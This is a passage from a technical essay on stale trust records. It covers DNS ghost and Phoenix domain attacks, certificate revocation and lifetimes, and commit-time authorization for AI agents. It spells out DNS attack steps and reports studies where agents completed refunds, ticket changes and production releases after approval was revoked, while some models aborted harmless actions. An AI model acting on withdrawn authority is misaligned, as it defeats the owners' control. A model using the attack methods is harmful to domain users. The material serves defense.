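An agent's memory could use a similar rule. The shop could let a customer's email change facts about that customer but not about the courier, instead of giving little weight to everything in strangers' emails. The March email about a new courier website would then have no effect, but a customer could still update their delivery address. The shop would still have to verify the sender, because a forged email could pass this rule as Kaminsky's forged replies did. The rule also can't stop people from lying about the facts they are allowed to change.

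### Ghost domains

When Salesforce's allowlisted domain changed hands, DNS correctly directed browsers to the new owner. But DNS itself can be out of date when a registry withdraws a name and resolvers keep using it. Registries and security teams revoke domains to stop phishing and cut off botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that receive orders through a domain. In 2012 Jiang and colleagues showed how the owner of a revoked domain could keep it working. They called such names ghost domains.

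The attack uses the fact that a domain's list of servers exists in two places. The parent has a copy, which it gives out in referrals, and the domain's own servers have another. Many resolvers prefer the domain's own copy, because a domain's servers are normally the best authority on its records. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the attacker owns phishing.com:

1. The attacker asks a resolver for a name under phishing.com. The resolver gets the delegation from .com and caches it for 24 hours.
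2. Twelve hours later, the registry deletes phishing.com from .com. The resolver's copy is still valid for another 12 hours.
3. Before it expires, the attacker gives their server a new name and asks the resolver to look that name up. The resolver uses the cached delegation, so it asks the attacker's server.
4. The reply includes a new delegation for phishing.com with a TTL of 24 hours. The resolver replaces the old record, and the 24 hours start again.

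The attacker can repeat the last two steps indefinitely. The attack needs no forgery, because phishing.com's real server supplies the record about phishing.com. The new record passes the bailiwick rule, and it passes the credibility rule because it ranks as high as the one it replaces. The resolver never queries the .com servers again, and only their response could show that the domain has been removed.

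Jiang and colleagues tested this on 19,045 public resolvers, using subdomains of a domain they had registered. Over 93% of the resolvers were vulnerable. More than 70% still resolved a revoked name a week after it was revoked and its original TTL expired. The TTLs ranged from 30 minutes to four hours, so the names lasted about 40 times as long as the longest TTL. With a shorter TTL, the attacker would only have had to renew more often.

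Cached records can also renew themselves without an attacker. In *The ghost domain problem in DNS, and what we're doing about it*, Geniar (2026) describes registries that withdraw a domain because its holder hasn't verified their contact details. The domain's servers keep answering after the withdrawal, so a resolver can continue refreshing its records. Oh Dear, Geniar's website-monitoring company, could therefore report such a site as working for days. The company now keeps cached records for at most one hour instead of a day and has its resolvers recheck delegations. Geniar concedes that a record refreshed within the hour could still get past these measures.

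### Phoenix Domain

After the 2012 disclosure, the makers of mainstream DNS software changed resolvers so that a domain's own servers could still update the list of servers in its delegation but could no longer extend the list's TTL. This worked well against the original attack. When Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried that attack on 210,029 resolvers in *Ghost Domain Reloaded*, only 1.4% still resolved the ghost domain after a month.

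But the fix covered only updates to a record already in the cache. Li and colleagues found two ways to make the resolver add a new record instead, and named the combined attack Phoenix Domain.

In one version of the attack, the attacker asks the resolver for a new name just before the delegation expires, and the resolver sends the query to the attacker's server. The server delays its reply for a few seconds, until the delegation has expired. The resolver then has no record to update, so it stores the delegation in the reply as a new one with a full TTL. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, since the delegation was valid when the resolver chose the server but not when it stored the reply. Four of the eight DNS programs that Li and colleagues examined were vulnerable.

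The other version uses subdomains, and it affected all eight programs and all 41 public DNS services tested, including those of Google and Cloudflare. Suppose the registry has revoked botnet.com. Before the cached delegation expires, the attacker's server creates a delegation for s.botnet.com with a new TTL. Before that expires, it creates one for s.s.botnet.com, and so on. A resolver starts from the closest delegation it has stored, so it never needs to query the .com servers about botnet.com. The original name eventually stops working, but names under the newest subdomain continue to resolve.

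This version has a limit, because a domain name can have at most 127 parts separated by dots:

longest possible survival ≈ 127 × TTL

Resolvers cap the TTLs they accept. With BIND's default cap of seven days, the subdomains could last for more than two years. A cap of one day reduces this to about four months, and a cap of one hour reduces it to just over five days. A short TTL helps here because the number of renewals is limited, which was not true of the original ghost attack.

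Li and colleagues tested the subdomain version on the same 210,029 resolvers. In a short test, 89% still resolved the attacker's names after the original record had expired. In a longer one, 40% still resolved them after a week and more than 25% after a month. The longer test used a TTL of one day and renewed the records every 18 hours. It probably failed on many resolvers because they capped TTLs at less than 18 hours. An attacker could renew more often, but would then reach the maximum name length sooner.

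A TTL limits trust in a record only if the software that stores the record enforces it. After a month, 3,929 resolvers, nearly 2%, still resolved a revoked name even though no attacker or anyone else had tried to renew it.

### Asking the parent again

In 2010, two years before the ghost domain paper, engineers had proposed a more thorough fix, in which the resolver would periodically query the parent zone to check that the delegation still existed. According to Li and colleagues, the DNS community couldn't agree on it and settled for the ban on extending TTLs.

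The proposal is now a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The latest version, *Delegation Revalidation by DNS Resolvers* (Huque, Vixie and Toorop, 2026), requires a resolver that uses the method to recheck with the parent when the shortest of the delegation's TTLs expires. These include the TTLs of the parent's copy and the domain's own copy. If the parent no longer lists the domain, or lists entirely different servers, the resolver must stop using everything it has cached for that name and all names below it. That should also defeat the subdomain attack, because the resolver would stop using its cached records for s.botnet.com along with those for botnet.com.

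Rechecking creates more traffic, and the method is optional. Huque, Toorop and Vixie say in their July 2026 presentation, *Delegation Revalidation*, that resolver developers "do their own thing" and that some prefer methods with fewer queries. They first published a draft of the method in September 2020. IETF's *Delegation Revalidation by DNS Resolvers* records that a final round of comments began in November 2025 and the draft has been waiting for the working group's chairs since January 2026. IETF's *Domain Name System Operations (dnsop)* still listed it as waiting in mid-September.

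BIND's developers prefer a different solution, which Surý, Vidal and Hunt (2026) propose in *Parent-Centric Delegation Handling in DNS Resolvers*. A resolver would choose servers only from the parent's list. It could still give users the domain's own list if they ask for it, but would never use that list to decide where to send its queries. The owner of a revoked domain could then not renew the parent's record, which would rule out both the ghost attack and the timing version of Phoenix Domain.

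The change carries some risk because the two lists can differ. Surý and colleagues cite a study that found differences for about 8% of domains under .com, .net and .org, or roughly 13 million. In practice, the change seems to break very little. BIND has worked this way since development version 9.21.21. Špaček compared the old and new designs 277 times on 98,764 different queries, and only one query failed permanently under the new design. The new design also gave more consistent answers, though it still had performance bugs. The proposal remains an individual draft that the working group hasn't adopted.

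Surý and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully stop the subdomain attack. The parent of s.botnet.com is botnet.com, so a resolver that accepts delegations only from parents will still accept one from the revoked domain's own server. A resolver could keep a domain from passing on authority that outlasts its own by giving each new delegation the earlier of two expiry times, its own and that of the delegation through which the resolver obtained it. If botnet.com had 12 hours left, s.botnet.com would get at most 12 hours too. This would require more frequent lookups for legitimate domains.

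The draft *Best Practices for Handling Deeply Nested Domain Delegations in Recursive Resolvers* (Li, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a narrower remedy. For names with more than ten parts, resolvers would either recheck with the parent or cache the records for only a short time, such as an hour. In a study the draft cites, over 99% of observed names had ten parts or fewer, so the extra work would be small. But an attacker who starts with botnet.com could still add eight parts without passing the threshold. That would keep the subdomains working for about nine days with a one-day TTL, or about two months with a seven-day TTL. The draft expired after six months, on 1 September 2026, and wasn't on the working group's list later that month.

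In agent systems, too, using a trust record can renew it. Suppose the shop gives "always allow" a TTL of 30 days but restarts the clock whenever the agent uses the tool. A tool in daily use would never come up for review, and its operator could return text that prompts the agent to call it again. The clock should restart only when an employee approves the tool again, or when the shop's software confirms the approval with a source that the operator doesn't control. Similarly, an agent that reads a false memory and saves it again should keep the original date so that the memory doesn't look newer.

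## Web certificates and the failure of revocation

If a forged DNS record sends the shop's agent to an attacker's server instead of its courier's, checking the server's web certificate should expose the fraud. A certificate is a signed file that links a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. When the agent opens the courier's website over an encrypted connection, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who has only poisoned a DNS cache doesn't have that key, so the connection fails.

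Certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates, and browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs to trust. For the basic type of certificate, the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain, usually by giving the applicant a random number and looking for it in the domain's DNS records or on its website. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets out the rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on. From 15 December 2026, a CA must confirm these checks from at least five remote locations, so poisoning a single resolver shouldn't be enough to obtain a false certificate.

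A certificate is a trust record bound to a name and a key. Browsers rely on it until its expiry date instead of having the CA check the domain again. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, treat certificates as a kind of cache for this reason, and identify three events that leave an outsider with a working key:

- Somebody steals the private key, or the site's owner exposes it by accident.
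- The domain changes hands, and the previous owner still has the key to an unexpired certificate.
- The site leaves a hosting company that had obtained the certificate on its behalf and kept the key.

The outsider can then impersonate the site to anyone whose traffic they can redirect, for example by running a Wi-Fi network or poisoning a DNS cache. To prevent this, a CA can revoke a certificate before it expires. The rules require it to do so within 24 hours of getting evidence that somebody else has the key, and within five days for most other problems. But revocation protects visitors only if their browsers receive notice of it.

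### Lists and live queries

CAs originally published revocations in certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which browsers were supposed to download regularly. The lists grew too large for this. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardized in 1999, lets a browser check a single certificate with the CA during a connection. This avoids the large download but adds a delay, which Mozilla measured at a median of 100 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the CA which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Browsers usually sent the query unencrypted, so others along the route could read it too.

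CAs' servers were also unreliable. Ristić (2025) explains in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that the major browsers took years to turn on OCSP, so CAs received few queries and invested little in answering them. When traffic grew, answers were often slow or missing. Some queries could never succeed, such as those sent from a hotel network before the guest had logged in and gained internet access.

Browser makers chose to fail open, so when a revocation check got no answer, the browser treated the certificate as if it had not been revoked. If browsers had failed closed, they would have refused to connect whenever an answer didn't arrive, and an outage at one CA could have made every site that used its certificates unreachable.

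This made OCSP nearly useless against an attacker with a stolen key. To use the key, the attacker has to control part of the route between the visitor and the real site, and from there they can usually block the OCSP query too. The browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Chrome stopped making these queries by default in 2012.

An answer could also be out of date. CAs prepared answers in advance and let other servers cache them. The rules allow an answer to remain valid for up to ten days, and Ristić surveyed several popular CAs and found lifetimes of about seven days. An attacker could save an answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expired.

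### Why must-staple failed

Engineers had a partial solution by 2006. With OCSP stapling, the website regularly fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and sends the certificate and the answer to the browser together. The visitor doesn't wait for a query, and the CA doesn't learn who is visiting. But a thief can leave out the answer, and a browser that fails open will still connect.

Must-staple, standardized in 2015, closed this gap. A site owner could ask the CA to mark the certificate so that browsers would reject it unless it came with recent confirmation from the CA that it hadn't been revoked. Browsers would then fail closed only for sites that had opted in, without putting others at risk.

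Firefox supported must-staple, but Chrome and Apple's Safari did not. Ristić suggests that one reason was the poor state of stapling in popular server software such as Apache and Nginx. If the software didn't fetch a new answer in time, a must-staple site would become unreachable even though nothing was wrong with its certificate. Site owners therefore risked an outage for protection that worked in only one major browser. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, only a very small percentage of its users requested must-staple.

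Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other CA, closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because a CA could keep records of people's browsing by accident or under a legal order, even if it didn't want to. The service also took a lot of resources to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists, which browser makers can condense and pass on.

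### CRLite and Chrome's shorter list

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compresses the revocation lists with a system called CRLite. The compressed data is a filter that can test whether a certificate has been revoked without containing the full list. Such a filter normally flags some valid certificates by mistake. Mozilla finds these mistakes in advance by testing the filter on the certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that CAs issue, and corrects them with a second filter.

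Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, traces the design to a 2017 paper and reports that Mozilla's first version, begun in 2020, still required too much storage and bandwidth. The improved version reached all desktop users with Firefox 137 in April 2025.

| | Firefox's CRLite | Chrome's CRLSets |
|---|---|---|
| Typical download | 300 kB a day | 600 kB |
| Updates | Every 12 hours | Daily |
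| Revocations covered | All of about 4 million | About 35,000, or 1% |

These figures come from Mozilla, which was promoting its own browser. Google selects the entries for Chrome's list, which could be sensible if it chose the most dangerous 1%. Mozilla argues that nobody can choose reliably, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason, and some of those probably involve stolen keys whose owners didn't want to disclose the theft.

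Firefox checks its stored copy of the revocation data, so an attacker can't defeat CRLite by blocking a query during the attack. They could presumably block the updates, but they would have to start before Firefox learned of the revocation. CRLite can only stop a stolen key from working if someone notices the theft. If the CA meets its 24-hour deadline and Firefox updates on time, the key should stop working within about a day and a half of being reported, plus Mozilla's processing time.

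CRLite doesn't protect other software. The shop's agent would probably connect to websites through a programming library or a command-line tool such as curl, and Ma and colleagues note that these generally don't check revocation by default, so the agent could accept a certificate that Firefox rejects. These tools do normally check the expiry date, because it is in the certificate itself and checking it needs no second connection.

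### How many outsiders hold working keys

Ma and colleagues compared five billion certificates with domain registrations, DNS records and revocation lists. They estimate that more than 15,000 new domains a day end up with a certificate whose key an outsider could still use. But the daily averages in their results add up to about 9,300 registered domains, or 22,400 if each subdomain counts separately, so 15,000 is best read as a rough estimate.

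The true number could be higher, because the researchers could detect changes of owner only for .com and .net domains that had lapsed and been registered again, and departures from only one hosting service, Cloudflare. But most of the affected domains had left Cloudflare, a large company that their owners had once chosen to trust. The study measured who could misuse a key and had no data on actual misuse. In a sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands, about 1% showed signs of malicious activity that coincided with a previous owner's access.

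They then calculated what would have happened if no certificate had lasted longer than 90 days, when the limit was 398.

| How the outsider came to have a working key | Affected domains per day | Fewer such certificates | Less time with a working key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key was stolen or exposed | 347 | 1% | 75% |
| The domain changed hands | 1,214 | Up to 56% | 87% |
| The site left Cloudflare | 7,722 | Up to 49.5% | 75% |

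The percentages in the last two columns differ because a shorter limit usually ends an outsider's access sooner instead of preventing it. Suppose a thief copies a key 30 days after the CA issues a 398-day certificate. The thief can use it for the remaining 368 days. With a 90-day certificate, the thief would have 60 days, 84% less, but the number of certificates with stolen keys would still be one.

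A 90-day limit prevents a stale certificate only if the theft, sale or departure happens after day 90, when the certificate has already expired. In the data, 56% of ownership changes happened that late, but only 1% of key compromises did. The 1% may not be typical, because a 2021 breach at the hosting company GoDaddy accounted for over 65% of the compromised certificates.

Even the larger reductions in the count are upper limits because they assume nobody renews the certificate. If a site renews every 90 days and a thief copies its key on day 200, the thief gets the key to the third certificate, which has 70 days left.

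### From 398 days to 47

The first version of the industry's rules let certificates last 60 months. By 2020 the limit had fallen to 398 days, and in April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce it much further. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities in favor, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported the reduction.

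The ballot's supporters argue that a certificate describes the situation on the day it was issued and becomes less reliable with time. They consider revocation too slow, patchy and costly to rely on alone, while browsers enforce expiry dates reliably. Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to replace weak cryptography, because old certificates expire sooner.

The vote also shortened the time for which a CA can reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain:

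| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Oldest domain check allowed | Longest trust after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, but its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027. Let's Encrypt will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

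Any Let's Encrypt user can already choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just under a week (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The rules don't require CAs to revoke certificates that last seven days or less. Ristić concludes that the web finally has "a plausible revocation checking story, even if it doesn't actually involve any revocation".

A 160-hour certificate expires about as soon as a cached OCSP answer would have. If somebody reports a key theft promptly, CRLite can protect Firefox users sooner, but the short lifetime also limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices and protects software that never checks for revocation. Let's Encrypt has no current plan to make these certificates the default, but they may still become common. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) predicts week-long lifetimes with Merkle Tree Certificates,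 a format designed to withstand quantum computers that Google plans to have in use by the end of 2027.

### When an old check supports a new certificate

The last column of the schedule adds the two limits before it, because a CA can issue a new certificate on the strength of an old check. Under the rules in force until March 2026, this could have happened:

1. On day 0, a domain's owner passes the CA's check.
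2. On day 30, the owner sells the domain but keeps their account with the CA.
3. On day 398, the former owner requests a certificate. The CA reuses the check from day 0 and issues one for 398 days.
4. On day 796, the certificate expires.

The former owner could impersonate the site for more than two years after selling it. The certificate was already stale when the CA issued it, because the domain had changed hands a year earlier. Ma and colleagues didn't count such cases, which is another reason their totals may be too low.

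The older limits still apply to some certificates. A certificate that a CA issued on 14 March 2026 can last until mid-April 2027, and the domain check behind it may date from February 2025.

Shortening only the certificate's lifetime would have left most of this problem in place. A 47-day certificate based on a 398-day-old check could still be trusted 445 days after the check. Even now, the rules would allow a CA to issue a seven-day certificate based on a 200-day-old check, for a total of 207 days. A thief who has copied only the key can't renew the certificate, so the seven-day limit is effective against them. A former owner who still has the account can keep renewing until the check is too old to reuse. A CA can avoid this by checking more often than the rules require.

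Another solution would be to make each certificate expire no later than the check behind it, like the cap on nested DNS delegations suggested earlier. This would have halved the old maximum to 398 days. But a certificate issued near the end of a check's life would last only a few days unless the CA repeated the check.

The ages of trust records in agent systems can add up in the same way. If the shop's monitor reuses a verdict for 30 days, and that verdict relied on a reputation score that was already 60 days old, the agent can act on evidence from 90 days ago. Each time limit looks reasonable on its own, so someone has to trace the decision back to the original evidence to notice how old it is.

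### What short lifetimes cost

Expiry fails closed: clients reject an expired certificate, so a forgotten renewal can make a service unreachable. On 31 August 2026, some Microsoft 365 customers couldn't connect to their email. *EX1464935* (Born's Tech and Windows World, 2026) reports error messages suggesting that Microsoft had let a certificate expire. The figure in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from a study by DigiCert, which sells certificates and software for managing them.

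Shorter lifetimes create more chances for such mistakes and leave less time to fix a problem at the CA. The table assumes that a site's software renews each certificate when a third of its lifetime remains.

| Certificate lifetime | Longest use of a stolen key without revocation | Renewals per year | Time to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 200 days | About 3 | 67 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | About 6 | 30 days |
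| 47 days | 47 days | About 12 | 16 days |
| 160 hours | 160 hours | About 82 | 53 hours |

The usual reply is that software should handle renewals. Let's Encrypt says it chose a 90-day lifetime because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand if necessary. Automation tools are now much more common. The ballot's supporters also point out that CAs have always had to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so every site should already be able to replace one at short notice. Many sites can't do this, and the schedule gives them until 2029 to prepare.

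This argument is fairly convincing for certificates that last 47 days, because a person can forget a yearly task, while software that renews certificates every month gets regular testing. It is weaker for certificates that last less than a week, because a renewal that fails on a Friday evening could take the site down before Monday morning. Ristić's *Bulletproof TLS Guide* says it isn't yet clear whether such short lifetimes will cause more outages, because too few companies have tried them.

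Automation can also prolong unwanted trust. Someone about to sell a domain probably wouldn't renew its certificates by hand, but Ma and colleagues warn that forgotten software may keep renewing them. A thief who still has access to a server can copy each new key, so short certificate lifetimes help most against a thief who has lost access or who got the key from an old backup.

Sites also become more dependent on their CA. With 160-hour certificates, a three-day outage at the CA could take down sites that hadn't arranged to use another one. Sites with longer certificates still depend on the CA, because it can revoke them. In October 2026 GoDaddy, which is also a CA, revoked more than 400,000 certificates because of a compliance problem, according to a customer's notice in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). The customer had to replace its certificate in a hurry,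 even though nobody had stolen its key. Newer renewal software can check whether the CA has set an earlier renewal date, so a CA can prompt sites to replace their certificates before it revokes them in bulk.

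## Checking authority at the moment an agent acts

A short certificate lifetime limits how old a check can get, but the facts behind an agent's decision can change within seconds. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this weakness in tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates agents handling email, payments, travel bookings and chat. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, because one call has to read a fact before another can rely on it. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it hadn't changed.

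Three defenses were tested, mainly with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. The third defense fused two tools into one, which removed the model's reasoning step between reading and acting. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap between the two actions from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

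With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These figures probably include only vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since Lilienthal and Hong had found vulnerable plans for most of the tasks when they checked by hand. The figures also measure opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the facts while ten open-source web-browsing agents were working, and all ten sometimes acted on outdated information. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. Jiang and colleagues' defense looks for changes to the page just before each click. This shortens the gap between checking the page and clicking from seconds to about a tenth of a second, but can't close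 it, because a browser can't freeze a page while an agent checks it and clicks. The ticket seller controls both the price and the sale, so it could close the gap by refusing any order submitted with an old price.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro first published the design for commit-time authorization in July 2026. Programmers say that a change commits when it takes lasting effect. At that moment, the service making the change must have at least one complete justification for the action, with up to five parts:

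- The **grant** is the permission itself. It must still be live, so nobody can have revoked it.
- The **premises** are the facts on which the grant depends, such as the version of a record that the approver saw. They must still be true.
- The **dependencies** are steps that have to finish first.
- The **binding** ties the justification to one exact action, including its target and amount.
- **Eligibility** means that the line of work behind the action may still act. If somebody has canceled that part of the task, it may not.

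Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and any other requirements depend on the action. For the online shop's $480 refund, the manager's approval must still be valid and must name this customer, order and amount. The policy might also require that the order hasn't changed since the approval, that the returned goods have arrived, and that nobody has canceled the agent's task.

Using the first letter of each part, the rule for an action *a* is:

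allow *a* if, for at least one justification *J*, G(*J*) and P(*J*) and D(*J*) and B(*J*, *a*) and E(*J*) are all true now

A careless program might check the parts separately:

allow *a* if G is true for some justification, and P is true for some justification, and so on

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show the difference. The ticket is now at version 8, and an agent is trying to change it. One reviewer gave approval 3 for version 7, and that approval is still live. Approval 4 was for version 8, but the reviewer has revoked it.

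| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Parts checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Is the version current? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

The separate checks combine two approvals into one that nobody gave. Every statement they rely on is true and comes from an honest source, so checking signatures wouldn't reveal the mistake. Commit-time authorization blocks the change because neither approval is complete. If approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead on that approval alone.

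To prevent such mixtures, each signed statement names the justification it belongs to, and the checker rejects any set of statements that name different justifications. This took seven lines of code in an integration with LangChain, and when Santos-Grueiro removed them, the mixed approval went through. A developer could easily leave out these lines, since each separate check is a simple lookup, but Santos-Grueiro constructed these cases and doesn't report any from real products.

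*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly requires a single live lease, or temporary permission, to cover everything an action does, so an agent can't combine two leases to cover it. But these leases don't record premises, so they wouldn't show that the ticket had moved from version 7 to version 8.

### CommitGate and the final check

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the rule. An agent submits an action with one or more possible justifications. For each one, CommitGate checks that the required parts are present and the signatures are genuine, looks up the current facts, and compares the binding with the action. It picks the first justification that passes.

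Somebody could revoke the approval just after that check, so the service checks again in the same atomic (indivisible) step as the change. A database can do this with a lock, which prevents anyone else from altering the relevant records until the step is finished. A revocation then takes effect either before the second check, which then fails, or after the change.

Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of checking authority on three small systems, which managed web accounts, tickets, and which branches of an agent's task could still publish their results. Each method was tested on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions. Rechecking only the resource, such as the ticket, let nine of the unauthorized actions through. An atomic check of the whole policy stopped all 12 and allowed every authorized action, whether or not CommitGate ran first. The safety therefore comes from the atomic check,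 while CommitGate adds earlier refusals, a choice among several justifications, and a report of missing evidence.

### What agents do when authority changes

The service's check would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had changed. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service's records. The agents' instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority when the service had no protection.

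| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some runs under its cyber misuse rules, which also catch harmless security work. The remaining runs may not be typical.

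The "no signal" results partly reflect the design of the test, since in most runs an agent without a status tool could not discover that the owner had withdrawn an approval. In the other 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change. GPT still completed the action without authority in eight of those 14 runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13, while Fable did so in six of the 11 it answered. The status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in only 12, and Qwen never did.

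A notice works only if it arrives before the agent acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could reach it. With LangChain's approval feature, once a person approves a call, LangChain runs it without consulting the model again, so even an attentive model may get no chance to react. In runs where the facts changed during the wait for approval, all 28 pending changes went through without valid authority, while CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs.

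An agent's own action can also invalidate an approval it has received. In another LangChain test, all five models grouped two changes to a ticket in one message, and a reviewer approved both for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain made the second change anyway each time, but the protected service rejected it.

Leaving the final decision to the model doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro told the models when a required fact had become invalid and asked them whether to proceed or abort. Qwen proceeded in 207 of these 215 cases. The other four models rarely proceeded, but they also aborted many harmless actions, and GPT aborted all 54. GPT favored rechecking the facts, which the test didn't allow.

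In coding tests that were closer to real work, agents on OpenHands fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then tried to publish the result to production, the version that users receive. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice under each condition. When the owner silently revoked the approval and the release service checked only the state of the code, all 12 runs published to production. When the service also checked the approval, none of the runs with a revoked approval published, and all 12 runs with a valid one still succeeded. The agents had a command for checking the approval, but none used it before first trying to publish.

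After the refusal, 11 of the 12 runs published to a separately approved test area, as instructed, and the other stopped. Qwen and Gemma usually failed to finish the coding work, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

The zero for protected runs isn't surprising, because Santos-Grueiro used the same rule to protect the service and to score the results. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 42 of each model's protected runs in the 18-task study, the agent still had a legitimate way to finish, such as completing a missing step. GPT found one in 30 of those runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. A company that adds the check should therefore expect some unfinished work as well as fewer unauthorized changes.

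Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks and received full marks, because the benchmark's scorer checks only the final database.

### Reservations between separate services

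The atomic check is fairly simple when one service holds both the approval and the record. If the shop keeps managers' approvals in one system and makes refunds through another, locking the refund system doesn't stop a manager from withdrawing approval in the other one. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation:

1. CommitGate picks a complete justification and sends it to the approval service.
2. The approval service checks it again and issues a reservation for the exact action, with the record's version, an expiry time and a single-use number.
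3. The refund service checks the reservation and marks its number as used, in the same atomic step as the refund.

A reservation resembles the signed tokens described earlier that agents pass to each other, but the service that makes the change consumes it. Santos-Grueiro tested the idea 300 times with separate approval and ticket services. The table shows what happened when the approver withdrew approval but the ticket stayed the same.

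| When approval was withdrawn | Check the ticket's version | Recheck both services, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last recheck | Change made | Refused | Refused |
| After the last recheck | Change made | Change made | Refused |

In every reservation test here, the approver withdrew approval before the approval service issued the reservation. If the approver withdraws approval afterwards, the reservation still works until it expires. In a simulated example, the approval service issues a reservation at time 10 that expires at time 12. The approver withdraws approval at time 11, but the ticket service still accepts the reservation at time 12 and refuses it from time 13.

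This brings back a stale trust record, though a much shorter-lived one than even the shortest web certificates. If the reservation's lifetime is *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, then

longest delay between issue and use = *τ* + 2*ε*

With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to one millisecond, the service could act on an approval for up to 302 milliseconds after the manager withdraws it. For the withdrawal to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to be able to cancel reservations, or both services would have to commit together.

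Making reservations expire sooner reduces this risk but causes more legitimate actions to fail. On cloud machines with 16 client programs changing different records, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. On a desktop computer running the 16 workers in one program, almost no actions finished within 100 milliseconds. The program itself typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it.

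A longer lifetime didn't help when all 16 clients tried to change the same record. The first change gave the record a new version, which made the other 15 reservations useless. Those clients would have to reread the record and get new reservations, and possibly new approvals.

CommitGate itself added little delay. Its first check took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program enforcing the same policy. The whole process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average, although the difference was 11 milliseconds in one desktop run. But the simpler program also used reservations. An organization that currently makes no such check would have to add the exchange with the approval service, which typically took 26 to 30 milliseconds in that desktop run.

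### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated Santos-Grueiro's experiments, but Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, independently found the same weakness. In their live test, one session of a coding agent requested approval to change a file. Before that approval came through, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. The software then checked the first session's user, file, operation and permission, but not whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version.

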